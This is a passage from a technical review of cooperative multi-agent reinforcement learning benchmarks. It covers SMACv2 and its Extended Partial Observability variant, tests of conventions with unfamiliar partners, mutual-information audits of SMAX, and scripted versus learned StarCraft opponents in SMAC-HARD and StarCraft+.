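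Agents can ignore messages, so a free channel cannot lower the best possible win rate. The reasoning agents' decline must come from chance or from poor use of the channel. The small gain for the other agents may mean that teammates had little useful information to report, especially since messages reached only teammates near enough to see the sender. But if those agents used messages badly, their gain would not measure how much good communication could help.

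### The Extended Partial Observability challenge

To make hidden information matter, Ellis and colleagues built a variant of SMACv2 called the Extended Partial Observability challenge (EPO). It has one scenario for each race and works as follows:

1. Six allied units face five enemies. The environment draws unit types and starting positions as in SMACv2.
2. The first agent to spot an enemy can always see that enemy when it is within sight range. If several agents spot it at the same step, the environment picks one of them at random.
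3. Every other agent immediately gets one random draw for that enemy. With probability *p*, the agent can see the enemy normally from then on. Otherwise the enemy remains invisible to it, even at close range.
4. If the first spotter dies, the next agent to have the enemy within sight range takes over its role, and the environment repeats the draw for the others.
5. The environment no longer supplies an action mask. An agent can order an attack on any enemy at any time, but an invalid order does nothing.

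Ellis and colleagues recommend *p* = 0, so at most one agent can see each enemy at a time. At *p* = 1, the normal sight rules apply. With all six agents alive, an average of 1 + 5*p* agents can see an enemy in range, which is one at *p* = 0, 3.5 at *p* = 0.5 and six at *p* = 1.

Suppose agent 2 is the first to spot a badly wounded Colossus at *p* = 0. The whole team should probably attack it, but the other five agents cannot see its health or position, even if they move closer. Agent 2 has information that its teammates need and cannot get themselves, so all four conditions hold.

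EPO has no message channel. Agent 2 can alert its teammates only through what they see it do, such as moving towards the Colossus. The agents would have to learn both the signal and the appropriate response during training.

### Results for different values of *p*

Ellis and colleagues trained QMIX and MAPPO at *p* = 0, 0.5 and 1, with three runs each and the same settings as in their main SMACv2 experiments. They published learning curves but no final numbers. Teams came close to solving the task in several cases at *p* = 1, but struggled to reach even modest win rates at *p* = 0.

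Teams did about as badly at *p* = 0.5 as at *p* = 0. Ellis and colleagues suggest that a group still struggles to agree on targets when agents have an extra 50% chance of seeing each enemy. This is a little surprising, because with six living agents, at least three can see a given enemy 81% of the time, which should often be enough for focus fire. One possible difficulty is that agents do not know which of their teammates can see the enemy. At *p* = 0, an agent that sees an enemy knows that no one else does, and at *p* = 1 it knows that every teammate in range does. At *p* = 0.5, it can only guess who can join an attack.

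The gap between *p* = 0 and *p* = 1 was generally smaller for QMIX than for MAPPO. Ellis and colleagues suggest that QMIX may make better use of the full state to overcome differences in what agents see. But the full state is available only during training, so QMIX would have to use it to learn policies that still work without it. The smaller gap alone does not show that QMIX's agents communicated better.

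The value of *p* made little difference when the action mask was present, probably in part because the mask revealed some of what EPO is meant to hide. An agent that could not see an enemy could still learn from the mask, without a teammate's help, that the enemy was in range.

With five agents against five enemies and no mask, the gap between *p* = 0 and *p* = 1 was smaller than with six against five. Ellis and colleagues believe that agents in the five-against-five battle, which was harder, were too occupied with basic problems for their choice of targets to matter much. Hidden information that is important in principle can therefore have little effect on the scores of teams that lose for other reasons.

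### A need for communication or a harder task?

Ellis and colleagues treat the gap between *p* = 0 and *p* = 1 as room for algorithms that learn to communicate implicitly. That is reasonable if a teammate has the missing information and an agent that received it could act on it.

A teammate usually has the information, but not always. The first spotter sees an enemy only while the enemy is within its own sight range. If it retreats and survives, the enemy can stand among the other five agents without any of them seeing it. The environment repeats the draw only after the first spotter dies, so until then nobody on the team may know where the enemy is. This resembles the crossroads battle in which neither Marine sees the enemy, and communication cannot reveal what no one observes. (An earlier sighting might still help.)

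It is less clear whether an agent can act on what it learns. Ellis and colleagues write in one place that at *p* = 0 only the first agent to see an enemy "can target it". If that is literally true, EPO prevents the other agents from attacking the enemy as well as from seeing it. Focus fire would then be impossible at *p* = 0 even with perfect communication, and much of the gap would come from lost firepower. The results with the action mask suggest otherwise, since a ban on joint attacks should have lowered win rates there too. More likely, agents can attack enemies they cannot see but seldom know when to do so.

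Even then, implicit communication may be too slow to supply all the information a teammate lacks. A 32-by-32 map has 1,024 squares, so identifying one takes 10 bits. A move in one of four directions conveys at most 2 bits, so an agent would need at least five moves to communicate an enemy's exact position, and by then the enemy may have moved. Walking towards the enemy is a faster but less precise signal, and it works only if teammates can see the agent walking.

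Low scores at *p* = 0 therefore show that these algorithms perform poorly when each enemy is visible to only one agent, but not how much of the loss better communication could recover. A direct test would keep *p* = 0 but automatically share the first spotter's view of each enemy with the whole team. If win rates rose almost to their level at *p* = 1, the missing information would explain most of the gap. If they barely rose, either the task is hard for some other reason or the agents failed to use the information they received.

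*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) already applies a similar standard to single-agent tasks. It checks that its tasks are "memory improvable", meaning roughly that better use of memory could improve performance. The equivalent for EPO would be to show that communication can improve performance on its tasks.

A high score at *p* = 0 would not prove that agents were communicating. If agents can attack enemies they cannot see, a team could try attacking the enemies in a fixed numerical order, since an invalid command only wastes a step. The agents would then sometimes focus their fire without communicating. Nobody has reported how well this plan would work.

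### How realistic is the blindness?

EPO's sight rule has no obvious counterpart in a real battle. A soldier whose view is blocked by a wall can walk around it, and someone standing next to an enemy can normally see that enemy. In EPO, an agent that loses the draw cannot see the enemy, wherever it moves, unless the first spotter dies. This is useful in an experiment because it stops agents from solving the problem alone by scouting. But it also removes a choice real teams often face, between going to look and relying on a colleague's report.

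*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* criticizes this kind of design more broadly, arguing that benchmarks which only delete features or add random noise do not represent the many forms of hidden information in real tasks, such as objects that block the view or an opponent's unknown intentions. EPO is more sophisticated than simple deletion because information hidden from one agent usually remains available to another, but the criticism still largely applies.

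Another remedy, adding noise, does not reliably make agents need their teammates. *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (2023) introduced MessySMAC, which begins each battle with several random steps and reverses the sign of observed values with a set probability. An agent may be able to correct many of these errors alone by comparing readings over time. It can also tell that a negative health value is wrong, because health cannot fall below zero.

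More natural tasks can also divide information between teammates. In the card game Hanabi, each player sees everyone's cards but their own, which they have to learn about from the other players' moves. *MASBench* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, splits the evidence needed to answer a question between two agents, who have to exchange clues in conversation. Even then, the agents may not need each other, because a language model may have memorized the answer in training.

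Published EPO results beyond those of Ellis and colleagues are hard to find. Recent work on SMACv2 generally keeps the ordinary sight rules, as *AgentMixer* and *SMAC-Talk* do. It is therefore unclear whether newer algorithms can narrow the gap between *p* = 0 and *p* = 1, and whether they would do so by communicating.

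## Whether a fixed joint plan counts as coordination

On 2s3z, open-loop teams did as well as teams that could see the battle, although no agent in them could see a teammate. To win, their units still had to attack suitable enemies at suitable times. Whether that makes them coordinated depends on what the word means, and researchers use it for at least three things:

- *Joint fit:* the agents' actions work well together. For example, five Marines all shoot the same enemy.
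- *Convention:* the agents follow a pattern fixed during training that works only because every partner follows it. The Marines might attack enemies in the order 1 to 6, when 6 to 1 would have done just as well.
- *Adjustment:* an agent changes what it does because of what its partners do during play. When a wounded Marine pulls back, a teammate moves forward to cover it.

A team can have one of these without the others. Suppose one team has learned to attack enemies in the order 1 to 6 and another in the order 6 to 1. Each team's actions fit together, but a mixed team of three Marines from the first and two from the second would split its fire. Five agents that each shoot the nearest enemy may happen to focus their fire without any convention. Adjustment can also depend on a convention. In the Extended Partial Observability challenge, walking towards a hidden enemy helps only if teammates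 have learned what the walk means.

### Are units that replay a plan coordinating?

In one sense, agents that follow a fixed joint plan are clearly coordinating. In the toy battle at the crossroads, neither Marine can win alone, and the plan "both go north, both fire" works because each Marine's orders suit the other's. Agents that find such a plan by trial and error have learned something about acting as a team, even if they never look at one another again. Similarly, most people would agree that drivers who keep to the left are coordinating, even though they don't negotiate with each oncoming car.

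One argument against counting a fixed joint plan as coordination is that the agents have little to do during the battle. A single programmer could write all five lists of orders in advance, and the battle would go the same way. The agents never face the difficulty that the Dec-POMDP model describes, in which teammates must act on different knowledge. There is also no reason to expect the plan to work if something unexpected happens. If Marine 3 dies early, the others keep following a timetable that relied on its shots.

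Both arguments are sound because they address different claims. The open-loop result shows that agents can win these scenarios without adjusting to their teammates during play, but it does not rule out that winning requires joint fit. A timetable that wins reliably is good evidence of joint fit, since its units had no other way to combine their attacks. The teams probably relied on conventions too, though Ellis and colleagues did not test this by mixing agents from different open-loop teams.

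Teams that receive observations may still adjust to their teammates, but a high win rate is not evidence of this in scenarios where open-loop teams win as often.

### Playing with unfamiliar partners

Giving agents partners who don't share their convention tests more directly whether they depend on it. The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes two versions of this test. In ad hoc teamwork, agents may have some time to get used to their unknown partners, while in zero-shot coordination they get none. Researchers usually compare the agents' cross-play score, which measures performance with new teammates, with their self-play score, which measures performance with the teammates they trained with.

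The card game Hanabi gives the clearest example of a convention failing, because a hint is useful only if both players interpret it the same way. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019) took the ten best agents from independent training runs of one algorithm and the best agent from another algorithm, and had every pair play 1,000 games. Scores fell sharply when agents played with partners they hadn't trained with, and some agents scored almost zero with all such partners.

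Results on SMAC show the same pattern, but less strongly. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) mixed agents trained by five standard algorithms, including QMIX, MAPPO and IPPO. Teams generally did significantly better in self-play than in cross-play. The gap was much smaller on the task with 10 units against 11, where QMIX agents scored 19.9 with each other and an average of 18.3 with agents trained by the other algorithms. MAPPO agents scored 19.9 and 17.1. If these scores are SMAC's shaped reward, which has a maximum of around 20, a modest fall in score could correspond to a larger fall in win rate.

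A high cross-play score does not prove that agents adjust to their partners. Different algorithms may all have learned to shoot the nearest enemy, in which case their agents would work well together without responding to each other. This could explain the small gap with 10 units against 11. A low score is easier to interpret because it means at least some of the team's success depended on familiar partners.

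Agents trained only with one another, through self-play, don't always fail with unfamiliar teammates. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) reports that IPPO agents in HeMAC, a benchmark with mixed types of agent, generalised to new teammates about as well as agents trained with a rotating set of partners. How much a team depends on its conventions therefore varies with the task. *Sequence Modeling for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) makes unfamiliar partners part of the SMAC task. The method under test controls only some of the allied units, and the others come from teams trained with different algorithms.

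### The Prediction Game

Tessera and colleagues (2025) built a small game to show how agents can succeed through conventions in a task that seems to require them to model each other. Four agents stand in a ring. At each step, every agent chooses an action and predicts what the other three are choosing at that moment. Each agent observes only what its two neighbours did on the previous step. The team shares a reward for accurate predictions.

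Tessera and colleagues used IPPO to train recurrent and feed-forward agents, each with its own network. They also trained blind versions of both, which did not receive even their own last action as input. After training, they replaced two of the four agents with partners that followed a fixed cycle and measured the scores again without further training. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Agents | Original team | Two partners replaced |
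|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Feed-forward | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Recurrent, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Feed-forward, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The blind feed-forward agents had even less information than an open-loop team in SMAC. Their input was the same at every step, so they couldn't plan different actions for different steps. The best they could do was favour the same action throughout, which is nearly enough in this game. If agent 1 always plays action 2 and the others have learned to predict action 2, they are always right about agent 1.

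The replacement partners held each action for a few steps before moving to the next. With four actions, a partner might play 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0 and then repeat. The starting action was partly random. An agent that could see such a neighbour could have predicted that it would repeat its last action and been right two times in three. The agents that could see did not do noticeably better than the blind ones, which suggests that they had never learned to use what they saw.

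The size of the drop fits this explanation. Suppose the score reflects only the two original agents' predictions, and each agent chooses among four actions. Each original agent can still predict the other correctly, because their convention survives, but has to guess what the two newcomers will do. Its predictions would then be right (1 + ¼ + ¼) / 3, or half, of the time. Tessera and colleagues do not explain how the newcomers count toward the score, so this is only a plausible reading. It would mean that the original agents were still coordinating with each other but had learned nothing that helped with anyone else.

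In a second experiment, Tessera and colleagues trained new agents from the start alongside two of the cyclic partners. No convention could help, because those partners never learned and did not always start with the same action. The recurrent agents now learned to identify the cycles and predict the partners' next actions. The feed-forward agents did worse, and the blind agents failed to predict the partners' actions.

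Tessera and colleagues also estimated the mutual information between observations and actions, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It was low in the original teams and much higher in the agents trained with cyclic partners. The low value is not strong evidence on its own, because if an agent always plays the same action, there is no uncertainty about its actions to reduce. But together with the scores, it supports their main conclusion that the networks could learn to use observations but had no incentive to in the original game.

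The agents that learned to follow cyclic partners had adjusted to those partners, but the experiment doesn't show whether they could adjust to a partner with a different pattern. The Prediction Game is also an extreme case, because its agents can make one another perfectly predictable, whereas marines in SMAC can't make the enemy predictable just by agreeing among themselves.

### Blind robots and a second look at SMAX

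The same 2025 paper tests more established benchmarks. In MaBrax, a different agent controls each part of a simulated robot's body. Each agent observes the angles and speeds of its own joints and its immediate neighbours' joints, and the team has to make the robot move forward. On five MaBrax tasks, feed-forward agents did better overall than recurrent ones. Tessera and colleagues suggest that the current state of a robot's joints is usually enough to determine the right movement, so memory adds little.

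Blind agents also earned what Tessera and colleagues call non-trivial returns on some of these robots. This shows that agents can earn a positive score on these tasks without observations, but it does not show how high a score would require them, or whether blind agents can match agents that can see.

Tessera and colleagues tested StarCraft-style battles on the five-unit SMACv2 map in SMAX, where recurrent IPPO agents clearly outperformed feed-forward ones. The estimated mutual information between observations and actions was about 22% of the maximum possible with ten actions. Between the recurrent network's memory and actions, it was about 33%. The corresponding figures for Hanabi were 69% and 32%. Tessera and colleagues concluded that SMACv2 was a significant improvement on SMAC but could demand more of its agents.

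The comparison with Hanabi is unreliable. In their 2026 audit, Tessera and colleagues again estimated how much information observations carry about actions, but as a share of the actual uncertainty about the agent's actions rather than of the theoretical maximum. The actual uncertainty never exceeds that maximum, so the shares should not have fallen. They rose on the five-unit SMAX map, to 29% for feed-forward IPPO and 33% for recurrent IPPO, but fell on two-player Hanabi to between 10% and 14%, which reverses the order of the two benchmarks. Hanabi observations contain many numbers, which makes estimates of mutual information unreliable.

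### Four measures of how a team plays

The 2026 audit covers 37 scenarios from several benchmarks, including MaBrax, Hanabi, SMAX, two versions of the cooking game Overcooked, and three tasks from MPE, in which simple particles move around a plane. On almost all of the scenarios, Tessera and colleagues trained recurrent and feed-forward versions of both IPPO and MAPPO, with ten runs each. They then asked how the trained teams had succeeded.

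Their measures use entropy, the uncertainty about a quantity. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information *I*(*X*; *Y* | *Z*) is the amount by which learning *X* reduces the uncertainty about *Y* for someone who already knows *Z*. For agent *i* at a given step, let *o*ᵢ be its current observation, *a*ᵢ its current action and *h*ᵢ everything it observed and did before that step. The four measures are then:

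- The memory gap is *J*(recurrent) − *J*(feed-forward), where *J* is a team's average reward. It measures how much better teams do when they have memory.
- Private information flow from agent *i* to agent *j* is *I*(*h*ᵢ, *o*ᵢ; *a*ⱼ | *h*ⱼ, *o*ⱼ). It measures how much agent *i*'s information helps to predict agent *j*'s action, beyond everything that *j* itself knows.
- Same-step action coupling is *I*(*a*ᵢ; *a*ⱼ | *o*ᵢ, *o*ⱼ). It measures how much one agent's action reveals about the other's at the same moment, beyond what their current observations explain.
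- Directed influence from *i* to *j* is the average over the battle of *I*(*h*ᵢ; *a*ⱼ | *h*ⱼ). It measures how much *i*'s past helps to predict what *j* does next, beyond *j*'s own past.

Tessera and colleagues divide each of the last three by the remaining uncertainty about agent *j*'s action, which gives a share between 0 and 1.

Two simple teams show how coupling and influence differ. In the first, two Marines follow a fixed joint plan. They alternate between firing and retreating by counting steps, and their current observations don't reveal whether the step is odd or even. An observer who knows one Marine's action therefore knows the other's, so the coupling is one bit. But each Marine's own past already determines its next action, so the directed influence is zero.

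In the other team, Marine 1 goes north or south at random while Marine 2 waits. At the second step, Marine 2 sees which way Marine 1 went and follows, which counts as adjustment. Marine 1's past now provides one bit of information about Marine 2's second action, so directed influence averages half a bit over the two steps. The coupling is zero because Marine 2's current observation already explains its action.

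A real team's directed influence is harder to interpret. If Marine 1 kills an enemy, Marine 2 may see the body and choose another target. Marine 1's past then helps predict Marine 2's action, though Marine 2 responded only to the enemy's death. Tessera and colleagues acknowledge that their measures detect statistical dependence rather than cause and effect.

Private information flow has a more basic problem, which is that it should always be exactly zero in decentralised play. Agent *j* chooses its action using only *h*ⱼ and *o*ⱼ, perhaps with some randomness of its own, so someone who knows *h*ⱼ and *o*ⱼ can't predict *a*ⱼ any better by learning what agent *i* knows. This holds even when Marine 2 follows Marine 1, because Marine 2 has to see the move before it can respond, and the move is then part of *o*₂.

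The estimates are nevertheless often above zero, probably because the estimator cannot fully account for what agent *j* knows. A teammate's partly overlapping record of the same battle then seems to add information. The estimates may still measure something real. They passed the audit's test in one of five layouts of the original Overcooked, where agents see everything, and in nine of 11 in the second version, whose designers deliberately hid information from teammates. Tessera and colleagues reasonably treat that contrast as support for the measure. But the estimates could reflect anything that makes an agent's choices hard to reconstruct from its own record, such as heavy use of memory.

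### Old and new maps compared

For the memory gap, a scenario passed if recurrent teams scored significantly higher than matched feed-forward teams and the recurrent teams' actions depended on the past. For each of the other measures, Tessera and colleagues shuffled the agents' actions within each battle, which destroys any real connection between them, and recalculated the measure. A scenario passed if the original value exceeded the average shuffled value.

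| Question | Old SMAX maps | New SMAX maps | All 37 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does memory raise the reward? | 9 of 9 | 3 of 3 | 16 |
| Does private information help predict a teammate's action? | 6 of 9 | 2 of 3 | 26 |
| Are actions coupled at the same step? | 4 of 9 | 0 of 3 | 24 |
| Does a teammate's past influence an agent's action? | 6 of 9 | 2 of 3 | 30 |

The nine old maps are SMAX versions of SMAC scenarios such as 2s3z and 5m_vs_6m, and the three new ones follow SMACv2, with five, ten and 20 units a side. None of the new maps passed the coupling test but two passed the influence test, so Tessera and colleagues suggest that these battles depend more on positioning over time than on simultaneous moves. That would make sense if random starts prevented agents from settling on a timetable. But four of the nine old maps passed the coupling test, which is not very different from none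 of three. About a quarter of random selections of three maps from the 12 would include none of the four that passed.

Two thirds of the old maps and two thirds of the new maps passed the test for private information. Tessera and colleagues infer that the redesign "may not have widened this gap as intended", and that some old maps may already have had meaningful partial observability. They are right to be cautious, because the evidence is thin.

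There are only three new maps, so a different result on one of them would have changed the share from two thirds to either one third or all. The maps also differ mainly in the number of units, so a pass with 10 units and a pass with 20 are hardly independent evidence about the design.

The comparison also doesn't test the original redesign. Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues (2023) explain in *JaxMARL* that SMAX gives units their StarCraft II ranges, even on the old maps. This was one of the redesign's changes, so SMAX's old maps are already partly updated. SMAX also leaves out Medivacs, Colossi and Banelings, and uses a different script for the enemy. Its new maps follow the ordinary SMACv2 scenarios, whereas Ellis and colleagues relied on a separate challenge to make hidden information matter.

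The threshold for passing was low. To be cautious about declaring a property absent, Tessera and colleagues took the highest value among the agents in each team, then the highest among the four kinds of training. If there were no real effect and each kind of training had an even chance of exceeding the shuffled average, at least one of the four would do so 94% of the time. Fewer maps than that passed, so the comparisons evidently weren't coin tosses. A pass can still represent a very small effect. Private information accounted for about 8% of the remaining uncertainty both for recurrent MAPPO on the old map 3s5z and for recurrent IPPO on the new five-unit map.

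Finally, these measures describe only the teams that IPPO and MAPPO produced. A better algorithm might learn to use private information that these two ignored on the new maps, and it might also win the old maps without the dependence that these two showed. Tessera and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Win rates have the same limit, because we cannot tell from how one team plays how every successful team must play.

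Their suspicion may still be right, because units in SMACv2 see further than they can shoot and usually start close to their teammates. Those facts are better evidence than a comparison of six of nine maps with two of three, especially since the measure being compared should be zero for every team.

### Why memory helps on maps that a timetable can win

Memory raised the reward on all nine old SMAX maps, whereas open-loop teams had won some of the same scenarios in SMAC while remembering nothing about the battle. These results are compatible because the two experiments removed different information. Open-loop agents had no observations but always knew the timestep. Rutherford and colleagues do not include the timestep in their list of what feed-forward agents in SMAX observe (health, position, previous action, weapon cooldown and unit type). A recurrent network can count steps for itself,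 so part of the benefit of memory may be that it lets agents track the time, which is all they need to follow a fixed plan.

The size of the memory gap on different maps fits this explanation surprisingly well. The table shows the five old maps in the audit with a clear open-loop result in the SMAC experiments.

| Map | Open-loop result in SMAC | Memory gap in SMAX |
|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | no visible gap to closed-loop | 1.24 |
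| 3s5z | no visible gap to closed-loop | 1.17 |
| 5m_vs_6m | no good policy | 0.36 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | no good policy | 0.34 |
| 6h_vs_8z | no good policy | 0.17 |

Memory helped most on the two maps where a fixed plan had been enough to win. This may simply be because the other three maps are harder. Half of the available reward in SMAX comes from winning, so a team that learns to win gains a lot at once. If teams rarely won on the harder maps with or without memory, memory could add little reward there.

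The observation measure is also consistent with a timetable. For feed-forward IPPO teams, current observations accounted for 64% of the uncertainty about actions on 3s5z and 68% on 5m_vs_6m, but only 29% on the new five-unit map. When every battle starts the same way, an agent at step 12 sees and does almost the same thing each time, so its observations would predict its actions even if it were only following a timetable. The higher figures on the old maps therefore need not mean that agents relied more on their observations there, which would be the opposite of what the redesign should have achieved. A feed-forward agent has no other input, so it must be using something in its observations, but that might be little more than a sign of how far the battle has gone.

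Memory may also have helped agents keep track of enemies that had moved out of sight, as the designers of these tasks hoped. The new maps provide better evidence of this than the old ones because memory helped on all three, and a clock should be much less useful when the teams and starting positions change every time.

The results for SMAX may not carry over to SMAC, even on maps with the same name. Samvelyan and colleagues found that agents in SMAC did not need memory on 3s5z but that it was crucial on 3s_vs_5z. In SMAX, however, the memory gap is larger on 3s5z (1.17) than on 3s_vs_5z (0.23). The different algorithms, rewards and simulators may each explain some of the difference. Neither paper by Tessera and colleagues reports open-loop teams on SMAX, so it is unclear whether such teams can win there at all. Adding the timestep to the feed-forward agents' observations would be a simple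 way to test the clock explanation. If that removed the memory gap on 2s3z, recurrent agents had probably been using their memory there mainly to tell the time.

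## Winning against one scripted opponent

The StarCraft experiments described so far vary what agents see, where they start or who their teammates are, but the enemy in each benchmark follows a single script. This makes win rate underspecified in a second way, because a team can win either by fighting well or by exploiting patterns in the script's behavior.

### The enemy's habits

According to *SMAC-Hard* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2024), the script orders every enemy unit to attack towards the place where the agents start. On the way, each unit attacks the nearest agents it can see, guided by a "hate value" that makes it keep switching targets. *SMAClite* (Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht, 2023) rebuilt SMAC without StarCraft II and gave the enemy one main command, to march to a location and attack anything it meets. Learning algorithms earned similar rewards in SMAClite to those in SMAC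 and kept their relative ranking, which suggests that SMAC's enemy does little more than this.

Teams can exploit such a simple enemy. Enemy units get stuck at the agents' starting point if they reach it and nothing draws them away. Deng and colleagues report that many trained teams win 3s5z_vs_3s6z by hiding, then attacking the stuck enemies one by one. Some of the sharp rise in win rates on that map between 2019 and 2021 may have come from this trick.

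Another example is 2m_vs_1z, an easy map included with SMAC, in which two Marines face one Zealot. The Zealot targets whichever Marine is attacking it, so the Marines take turns shooting, which keeps it switching between them. This may well be real coordination, with each Marine responding to the other, but the tactic works only against an enemy that switches targets this way.

Random starting positions do not solve the problem. SMACv2's random teams and positions change only the starting distribution ρ of the Dec-POMDP, but the enemy's rules are part of the transition function *P*. A fixed sequence of actions fails when the start changes, but a team that watches the enemy can still exploit its scripted behavior. For example, two Marines can take turns shooting the Zealot wherever the battle begins.

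### Two scripts on one map

To show how much the script matters, Deng and colleagues replaced it on 10m_vs_11m with two simple alternatives, one where the enemy attacks the nearest Marine and one where it attacks the weakest. They trained QMIX and MAPPO for two million steps, with five runs each, and both won all or nearly all their battles against either script alone. When the enemy chose between the two scripts at random, QMIX won 36.9% of battles and MAPPO 39.4%.

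Recordings of the battles suggest a reason. A wounded Marine should step back from an enemy that attacks the nearest Marine, so that the enemy shoots someone else. If the enemy attacks the weakest Marine instead, the wounded one should move forward as bait while its teammates shoot. A team facing the mixture has to work out which enemy it faces before it knows which to do.

That uncertainty cannot explain the whole drop. A team trained only against the nearest-target script wins almost every battle against it. If the two scripts are equally likely, that team would win about half of the mixed battles even if it lost every battle against the other script. QMIX and MAPPO did worse than this, so they failed to learn a better policy that existed. One reason may be that each team faced each script in only about half of its training battles.

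### SMAC-HARD and its transfer test

Deng and colleagues turned this idea into a benchmark, SMAC-HARD, which keeps SMAC's scenarios but gives the enemy several scripts. They wrote the scripts with help from language models. One module generated a strategy for each side, others turned the strategies into code, and a critic module proposed improvements after simulated battles. The environment picks among the scripts at random, with equal probabilities by default. Researchers can also write their own scripts or let a learning algorithm control the enemy.

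The table gives QMIX's win rates as percentages. The last column is for teams that trained for ten million steps against SMAC's original script and then faced the mixed scripts without further training. The maps 8m (eight Marines a side) and MMM (MMM2 with equal armies) are not among the standard 14.

| Scenario | Original script, 2M steps | Mixed scripts, 2M steps | Mixed scripts, 10M steps | Trained on original, tested on mixed |
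|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | 98 | 81 | 96 | 4 |
| MMM | 98 | 82 | 99 | 0 |
| 2s3z | 97 | 34 | 41 | 5 |
| 10m_vs_11m | 95 | 36 | 68 | 0 |
| 5m_vs_6m | 54 | 32 | 44 | 0 |
| 2s_vs_1sc | 99 | 2 | 76 | 0 |
| 3s_vs_5z | 78 | 21 | 34 | 53 |
| 2m_vs_1z | 99 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The most extreme case is 2m_vs_1z. All five algorithms that Deng and colleagues trained won about 99% or more of their battles against the original script and none against the new scripts. In SMAC-HARD, the Zealot keeps chasing one Marine, so taking turns no longer helps, and that Marine has to run continuously while the other shoots. Deng and colleagues describe this as the winning strategy, but no team won, so their results do not confirm that the battle is winnable.

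Some other low scores are probably due more to training than to the enemy. On 3m, where each side has three Marines, QPLEX won 99.6% of mixed battles after two million training steps but only 4% after ten million.

The transfer test, in the last column, covered four algorithms. On 12 of the 23 scenarios, none of them won any battles. QMIX won 99% of battles on MMM after training against the new scripts, so on maps like that one the scripts were not simply too strong. Deng and colleagues conclude that teams trained in SMAC learn opportunistic tactics that suit one enemy.

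The conclusion is plausible, but the test changed more than the scripts. Deng and colleagues also converted the maps for two players, switched off the default attack orders and altered how the environment carries out the two sides' actions. They report no test of the original script in the new environment, which would show how much these changes matter. The doubt is greatest on 2s_vs_1sc, where the only enemy is a Spine Crawler, a defensive structure with few tactics to vary. All four algorithms won about 99% of battles there against the original script but won none in the transfer test.

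Teams of three Stalkers transferred much better. MAPPO's transferred teams won 41% of battles against three Zealots, 45% against four and 54% against five, and QPLEX's won 36%, 51% and 86%. Deng and colleagues suggest that a team can beat three Zealots by attacking aggressively but has to learn proper kiting to beat five, and that kiting works against more than one script. The results for the other two algorithms fit this explanation less well. QMIX's teams did best against four Zealots, and those of HAPPO, which is related to MAPPO, won no battles against four or five.

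QPLEX's 86% also shows that a low score on SMAC-HARD need not mean the battle is hard to win, since QPLEX teams that trained against the mixed scripts won only 50% on the same map. The teams apparently learned kiting better from the original script than from the mixture that Deng and colleagues used for testing.

### Later work with SMAC-HARD

Some newer algorithms do well against the mixed scripts. In *MARPO*, Wu, Gan and colleagues (2026) trained a modified version of MAPPO for ten million steps on six SMAC-HARD maps. The modified version won 87% of battles on 3s5z, compared with 71% for MAPPO, and 74% on 10m_vs_11m, compared with 53%. On 3m, 3s_vs_4z and 2c_vs_64zg, both methods won at least 97%, so these maps barely distinguish them.

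These teams trained and tested on the same mixture, so their scores do not measure how well they would play against a new script. A fixed set of scripts is harder to exploit than one script, but a team can still learn how every script in the set behaves. The transfer test addresses this problem, but Wu and colleagues did not report one.

Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *SLICR*, extended SMAC-HARD by using learning algorithms to create the opponents. They also give an example that helps explain why a perfect score against varied opponents may be impossible. A ship can reach port by two routes, and a pirate can wait on either. Neither can see the other. Each route is safe if the pirate waits on the other one, but no route is safe in both cases. Similarly, a team might be able to beat each script in a set if it knew which one it faced, but still have no single policy that beats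 them all, unless it can tell them apart in time.

### Algorithms against each other

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *StarCraft+*, went further and let learning algorithms control both armies. Their environment, the StarCraft II Battle Arena (SC2BA), has two modes:

- In paired mode, two algorithms train against each other, so each team's opponent keeps changing.
- In mixed mode, one algorithm trains against nine fixed opponents: eight previously trained teams and the built-in AI. The environment picks one at random for each battle.

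Li and colleagues tested eight algorithms, including QMIX, VDN and QPLEX. They used seven symmetric scenarios for paired mode, with mirrored starting positions and equivalent views so that neither side had an advantage. They also penalised both teams for a draw, to discourage them from avoiding a fight.

In paired mode, win rates fluctuated and stayed well below the near-100% scores common in SMAC. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that no fixed strategy can win consistently against an opponent that adapts, but the win rates are lower because at most one side can win each battle. If every algorithm meets every other equally often and a share *d* of battles are drawn, the average win rate across algorithms is (1 − *d*)/2, which is at most 50% however well all eight play.

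DOP, an algorithm that learns policies directly, led on four of the seven scenarios for most of training, and QMIX led on two. The two finished about level on 8m and 2s3z, but DOP was far ahead on MMM and the scenario with 25 Marines on each side. The main paper does not rank the same eight algorithms against the built-in AI, so it is unclear how much the change of opponent altered their order.

The results differ most clearly from SMAC's on 5m_vs_6m, where five Marines fight six. By 2021, tuned versions of QMIX and MAPPO were winning about 90% of these battles against the built-in AI. Li and colleagues gave the six Marines to COMA, the weakest algorithm in their symmetric battles, and the five Marines to each algorithm in turn. The five Marines lost almost every battle, even when DOP controlled them.

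Li and colleagues write that nine Marines cannot beat ten in StarCraft II. This is false against the built-in AI, since teams regularly win 10m_vs_11m, but it may be true when both sides fight equally well. A high win rate on an asymmetric SMAC map therefore depends on the built-in AI's weakness as well as the team's skill. Five agents that lose to six Marines controlled by COMA may have had no way to win, so the loss does not show that they coordinated badly.

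Mixed mode gave steadier results because its opponents did not change during training. DOP reached an average win rate of about 80% across ten scenarios. On 5m_vs_6m, no algorithm exceeded a 50% win rate.

Li and colleagues then tested whether varied opponents produce better teams by having teams from both modes play teams trained only against the built-in AI. The SC2BA teams won more often. Paired-mode teams did slightly better than mixed-mode teams, though they may have benefited from training for ten million steps rather than two million.

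They also tested DOP and QMIX against the built-in AI. On 8m, 5m_vs_6m and 10m_vs_11m, teams trained in mixed mode found winning strategies sooner than teams trained against the built-in AI alone. This result is useful, but it does not show that the mixed-mode teams could handle an unfamiliar enemy, because the built-in AI was one of their nine training opponents.

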